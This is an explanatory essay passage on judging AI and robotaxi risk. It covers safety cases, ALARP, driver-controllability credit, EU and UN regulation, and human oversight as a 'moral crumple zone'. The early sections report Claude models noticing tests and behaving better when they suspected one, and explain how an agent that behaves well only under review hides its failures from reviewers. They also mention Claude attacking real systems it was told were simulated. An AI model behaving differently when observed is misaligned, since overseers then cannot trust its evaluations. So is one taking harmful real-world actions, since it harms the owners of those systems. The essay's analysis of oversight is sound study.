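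Anthropic's own assessments provide some evidence of this. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the police tip. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of extreme behaviour because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Upstox, a financial news site, reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate.

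Observation can also distort the measured value of human review. Suppose people review a tenth of an agent's actions. If failures are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed work, the reviewers see a tenth of them and can estimate the total. If the agent behaves well wherever it finds signs of review, the reviewers see no failures, even if it fails elsewhere. In the covariance formula, the agent then fails only in situations where a person is certain to miss the failure. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training might have produced good behaviour in situations that resemble tests and less reliable behaviour in others.

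Anthropic replied that its testing still works, citing improved tests, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and behaviour in pilot deployments. It did not think that Opus 4.6's awareness of tests was hiding important problems. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, similarly concluded that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. Pilot deployments are good evidence about common problems because they produce plenty of examples, but they are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which they would almost certainly not include. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

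A model that mistakes a real situation for a test could be more dangerous than usual. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude attacked real systems after being told in its instructions that everything was simulated. The same actions would have been harmless if that had been true.

### Putting numbers on unprecedented catastrophes

No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries some researchers, such as the collapse of a civilisation, so the rate of such catastrophes cannot be calculated from past cases. People disagree about whether to estimate it anyway.

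Supporters of numerical risk estimates can argue that a decision to deploy a system already implies a judgement about its risk, and that words conceal that judgement. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths on the first reading and one on the second. With numbers, the two readers would at least discover that they disagree. Kaplan and Garrick's row for unknown scenarios follows similar reasoning.

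Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one possible pathway to extinction in six transitions, from a hazardous use of AI through real-world effects, wide propagation, failed intervention, catastrophe and failed recovery to a permanent outcome. They decline to give a probability of extinction. Each transition needs its own evidence. Showing that an agent can break into a computer, for example, doesn't show that the damage would spread or that nobody could repair it. They also object that there is no agreed scale for measuring AI capabilities against society's means of controlling them.

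Multiplying guessed probabilities can give a misleadingly precise result. If one analyst gives each of the six transitions a probability of 10%, the whole pathway has a probability of 1 in a million. If another gives each one 30%, the result is about 1 in 1,400, which is 729 times higher. Neither analyst could easily prove the other wrong about any single transition.

The objection is strongest against a single overall figure. It is weaker against giving a range for each transition, with reasons, because this shows where analysts disagree and what evidence might settle the disagreement. Relative claims are also easier to defend. If a new control halves the chance that intervention fails and changes nothing else, it halves the risk of that pathway, whether the risk began at 1 in 1,400 or 1 in a million. But someone still has to show that the control would work in a situation that has never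 occurred, against a system that may have behaved differently in every test.

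## How developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

Developers usually have to decide whether to deploy a system long before they can tell from its record how often it fails catastrophically. In many industries they explain their decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues report that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case lets others inspect the developer's reasoning, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

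### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, with funding from Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. In a safety case, the developer makes claims about the system, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night". The developer supports claims with evidence, such as test results, and with reasoning, called the argument, that connects the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. A claim the developer leaves unsupported is an assumption.

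The developer must also justify how they divided the safety claim into smaller claims. Evidence that a car copes with ten hazards does not show that it is safe if there is an eleventh that the developer has not considered.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a video of the car failing to stop for a pedestrian at night. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, the developer might discover that all the night tests took place under street lamps. The car may still stop on unlit roads, but the tests are now only weak evidence that it will. The developer can then run more tests or narrow the claim to lit streets.

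One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Combining the remaining doubts into a single level of confidence is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic, and assessors often simply judge whether the doubts are still significant.

### A safety case for a remote operator

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that a remote operator reduces severe collisions tenfold. The claim compares the same cars with and without the operator. If the cars would have $F$ severe collisions without help, the operator prevents a share $C$ of them, and wrong interventions add $A$ new ones, the company has to show that

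$$F(1-C) + A \le \frac{F}{10}.$$

The operator must therefore prevent at least 90% of the collisions, and more if the operator also causes some. The company could support this claim with six smaller ones.

| What the company must show | Possible evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time: the operator can act before the last safe moment | Response times from drills and road records, including the slowest | Some failures give no warning |
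| The right information: the operator can see what is wrong | Tests in which operators judge scenes from the car's own video | Glare blinds the cameras and the operator together |
| Authority to act: the operator's decision takes effect | Logs of commands that the car carried out or refused | The car rejects correct advice, or staff wait for a manager's permission |
| Capacity under surge: an operator is free when needed | A drill with hundreds of requests at once | The same event also cuts the mobile network |
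| Limited dependence: the operator succeeds where the software fails | Success rates measured only in situations that defeat the software | Most of the test situations were easy |
| Monitoring in service: the company notices if any of this stops being true | Live records of waits, wrong answers and inserted test failures, with a level at which service stops | A software update creates a new kind of failure that the records do not cover |

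Each of these claims could look well supported while the main claim is false. Say the operator has enough time in 98% of dangerous failures, the right information in 97% of those, and effective authority and a free moment in 99% each of the cases that remain. The operator then prevents about 93% of the collisions, a nearly 15-fold reduction. But if 5% of the software's failures have a cause that also disables the operator, the share of collisions that still happen rises from 6.8% to

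$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.068 \approx 0.115,$$

and the reduction is only 8.7-fold. To keep the tenfold claim, the company would have to show that shared causes account for less than about 3.4% of failures, and that operators never cause a severe collision themselves. Human reliability analysts would call 5% "low" dependence.

A stronger objection to remote assistance as companies now run it is that an agent who only answers questions can't help with a collision that begins at speed, when the car hasn't asked for help. If only a fifth of severe collisions follow a request for help, even a perfect agent would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.25. The company could still make a narrower claim about cars that have stopped and asked for help.

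Monitoring could not prove the tenfold reduction quickly either, because severe collisions are too rare, but it can show much sooner that an assumption has failed. If a company's safety case assumed waits of a few seconds, monitoring would have shown within minutes of the surge in San Francisco that the assumption no longer held.

### Three tests of acceptability

Developers need a standard for judging even a sound estimate of the remaining risk. According to Koopman and Widen, Britain's main criterion is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, while regulators in the US and the EU ask for the absence of unreasonable risk. Carmakers, especially in Germany, often aim to be no worse than a human driver. A regulator can also set a numerical limit, such as the aircraft threshold of one failure per billion flight hours.

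These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same rare disaster. In the earlier example, a fleet of driverless cars kills 50 people a year in ordinary collisions and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills 1,000 more. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year over the same distance.

The fleet easily passes the comparison with human drivers, since its expected toll is 51. It would still pass if the yearly chance of the faulty update were 1 in 25, because the expected toll would then be 90. At that rate, the fleet would have about a two in three chance of running for ten years without the disaster, so its record would probably look better than the expected toll. Human drivers have no equivalent of a faulty update that makes thousands of them crash on the same day, and Waymo's crash record is evidence only about ordinary driving.

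The human standard is also imprecise. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, so the choice of roads alone can determine whether a car meets the standard. People may also want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In one survey Koopman and Widen cite, people would tolerate automated cars that were four to five times as safe, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Supporters of early deployment argue that even a 10% improvement is enough, because delay would lead to more deaths.

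Koopman and Widen treat the comparison as necessary but not sufficient. They want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians, even if total deaths fall. They also want a computer driver that runs a red light and kills someone to count as negligent, as a human driver would, even if the technology saves many lives overall.

Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the company values preventing a death at $10 million and counts a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is over three times the benefit. Releasing each update to a tenth of the fleet first would limit the disaster to 100 deaths and save 0.9 expected deaths a year, worth $9 million. The company would have to do this unless it cost more than $27 million a year. Starting with a twenty-fifth of the fleet would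 limit the disaster to 40 deaths but save only another 0.06 expected deaths a year, so the company could refuse if the smaller release added more than $1.8 million to the annual cost.

This calculation uses the expected toll, so it gives a disaster no extra weight unless the assessor chooses a larger multiple for it. It also fails when the severity is treated as infinite. Feakins and colleagues note that severity would appear infinite if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so a developer who treated the severity as infinite would have to adopt every measure that lowered the chance, including not deploying the system. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to assign the catastrophe a finite value.

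A limit on deaths per mile is also an average, so it counts one accident that kills 50 people the same as 50 accidents that kill one person each. A numerical target distinguishes disasters from smaller accidents only if it depends on how many people a single accident kills. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combined the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with a separate limit for large industrial accidents. It considered the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table applies that limit to the fleet.

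| | Update goes to every car at once | To a tenth of the fleet first | To a twenty-fifth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a faulty update | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected deaths per year, all causes | 51 | 50.1 | 50.04 |
| No worse than human drivers | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| ALARP | Fails if the first stage costs under $27 million a year | Fails if the smaller stage costs under $1.8 million more | Passes unless another affordable measure exists |
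| At most 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The pass in the last row is a little artificial, because 40 deaths is just below the threshold. A limit that tightens gradually as the number of deaths rises, drawn as a line on the exceedance curve, would avoid this.

A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year is impossible to confirm from experience, since the rule of three would require 15,000 years without such an accident. The company has a better chance of showing that the accident can't be that large. An inspector can check whether the update system really stops after a twenty-fifth of the cars, but not whether a faulty update is really a one-in-5,000-year event. (The inspector would also need evidence that the company would detect the fault before releasing the update to the rest.)

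### Credit for a driver who may not be there

Carmakers already reduce some safety requirements because they expect a person to cope with failures. Under the automotive standard ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm (controllability). These ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part, from level A up to level D. For the most severe and frequent hazards, the requirement is level D, but it falls to C if at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm and to B if at least 99% could.

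Relying on the driver to compensate for a failure is reasonable in an ordinary car. If power assistance for the brakes fails, most drivers will press the pedal harder. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, object to relying on the same assumption for a self-driving car. The vehicle's parts may meet the standard only because its designers assumed a competent driver. If nobody is driving, the software has to do everything that driver would have done.

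Suppose a brake fault occurs once in 100 million hours and 99% of drivers cope with it. The fault then causes a crash once in 10 billion hours. If a company removes the driver and the software can't compensate for the fault, the rate of crashes from this fault rises a hundredfold, although the brakes are as reliable as before.

Koopman, Kane and Black list other things drivers do that nobody has specified, such as controlling a car after a tyre bursts, or steering it to a stop by starlight after the headlights fail. A company that adds driving software to another maker's vehicle may not know which of these the maker relied on. Koopman and his colleagues recommend obtaining the maker's assumptions or working them out from the design, then checking whether the software can do the same things. Developers should also assume that defects already seen in production cars, such as sudden unintended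 acceleration, can happen in theirs. A remote agent is a poor substitute for the driver when a tyre bursts, because there is no time to send a question.

The credit is also doubtful when the driver only supervises. Safety arguments for driver assistance rely on the driver correcting the system's mistakes in time. The hypothetical supervisor from the earlier examples, who catches 62% of failures, would qualify for no credit under the 90% threshold. A success rate measured with drivers who are steering and watching the road may be far too high for drivers whose car has done both for the past hour.

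### What the law asks

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the system's overall residual risk, is judged acceptable. A low overall risk therefore doesn't excuse an unacceptable risk from one hazard. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

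Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

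van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully settle how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Standards could help, since the law presumes that a provider who follows an official one complies with the matching requirement. But the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

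The AI Act also applies to driverless cars only indirectly. Vehicles and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The July amendment moved industrial machinery to a similar arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change, explains that the European Commission must now write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

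The newest international rules on automated driving make the safety case compulsory. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 treaty will accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada backed identical rules under a 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement. The 1958 treaty's version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

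UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems mainly requires manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and evidence that their systems are free from unreasonable risk. They must also report significant events once the cars are on the road (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Auditors must check the manufacturer's safety management, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

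The rules give manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they meet that standard. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contains no single performance figure. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of such a driver or judge the system's behaviour directly, so two companies could pass using different tests. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but much then depends on how well the approval authority can challenge a safety case.

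The largest gap concerns the people who support the cars remotely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises an April proposal by the British research group WMG, which found that the draft refers to remote roles 19 times but defines only one, remote termination. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group lists remote assistance among the matters that the first versions do not address. An authority could still ask how a company would handle a power cut, but no common rule sets how many remote agents are enough or how quickly they must answer.

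### Applying these ideas to advanced AI

Systems are hardest to judge when their own developers can't predict how they will behave. In their October 2026 paper, van Lier and colleagues consider robots that keep learning after deployment. They argue that nobody can align such a robot fully with human values, partly because people's values differ and change, and that even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. They conclude that the remaining misalignment is acceptable only if the residual risk is limited, justified and open to revision.

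To show that a risk is limited, a developer has to consider how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms could add up. To show that the risk is justified, the developer has to consider who bears it, who had the power to accept it and whether victims can get redress. For example, Waymo's cars may have posed a small risk to each child near Austin's school buses, but neither the children nor the school district had accepted that risk.

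Arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable need to be revised when the facts change. Van Lier and colleagues compare this with playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children. They propose introducing robots in stages, first in places such as museums and hospitals with several people supervising, and only later in homes. At each stage, people should be able to predict the robot's behaviour well enough to intervene effectively, and to stop the trial if the risk grows.

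These conditions cover things that a comparison of death rates misses. But they include no threshold, and "reduced as far as reasonably possible" raises the same questions of cost as ALARP. Staging also protects best against harms that appear early and on a small scale. A type of robot that behaves well in a hundred museums could still have a fault that appears only after it is in a million homes. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work.

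In a March 2026 paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, Feakins and colleagues say they think AI developers have borrowed the name of the method without enough of its substance. They say that in most of these safety cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case for an AI model should likewise cover the choice of training data and methods, and continue until the developer retires the model.

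They also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published example, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was sufficient. Some AI researchers object that safety cases may encourage developers to defend a conclusion instead of looking for problems. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should come from a continuing search for hazards and record what the developer did about each one.

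This criticism is especially important if a model can recognise tests, because there is then serious reason to doubt that test results support the developer's case. Evidence about training would add independent support, but nobody yet knows how much. Feakins and colleagues offer an outline that covers deception by a model and help with weapons of mass destruction. The outline organises the evidence but doesn't show how much would be enough. They also leave the decision to accept the remaining risk to a "risk owner", who in their examples is the developer. That decision needs further justification by van Lier and colleagues' standard when most of the people at risk are outsiders.

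### Human oversight and blame

A person in the loop can make a safety case look stronger than it is. An operator with little real control can also take the blame when the system fails, which protects the company and its technology. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

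The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was significantly at fault, but Uber had made the car's safety depend on her attention and seldom checked that she was paying attention.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the supervision these policies require. Green argues that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shifts responsibility to the staff who work with it. On this view, a duty like Article 14 could give a company a reason to deploy a system it should have rejected.

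The best reply is that oversight can be specified and tested like any other protection. Green's own proposal is similar. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its oversight works, and the public could review both before deployment. For a safety operator, the specification would state which failures the person must catch, how much time and information they will have, and what they may do. The company could then insert test failures without warning. If its operators caught 29 in a row, it could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of failures of that kind.

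Such a test would also make blame fairer. If most trained operators fail it, the company has asked for something people can't reliably do and shouldn't blame the operator on duty during the real failure. If nearly all of them pass, an operator who was watching television has much less of an excuse.

Testing alone does not determine who pays for a crash. Koopman and Widen propose that the manufacturer should be responsible when its computer driver is negligent, even if a licensed driver was asleep in the car, as the design allowed. They also want safety records to include every crash, whoever was at fault. A robotaxi that brakes without reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver and never be legally to blame. If the company could leave those crashes out of its record, it would have little reason to fix the braking.
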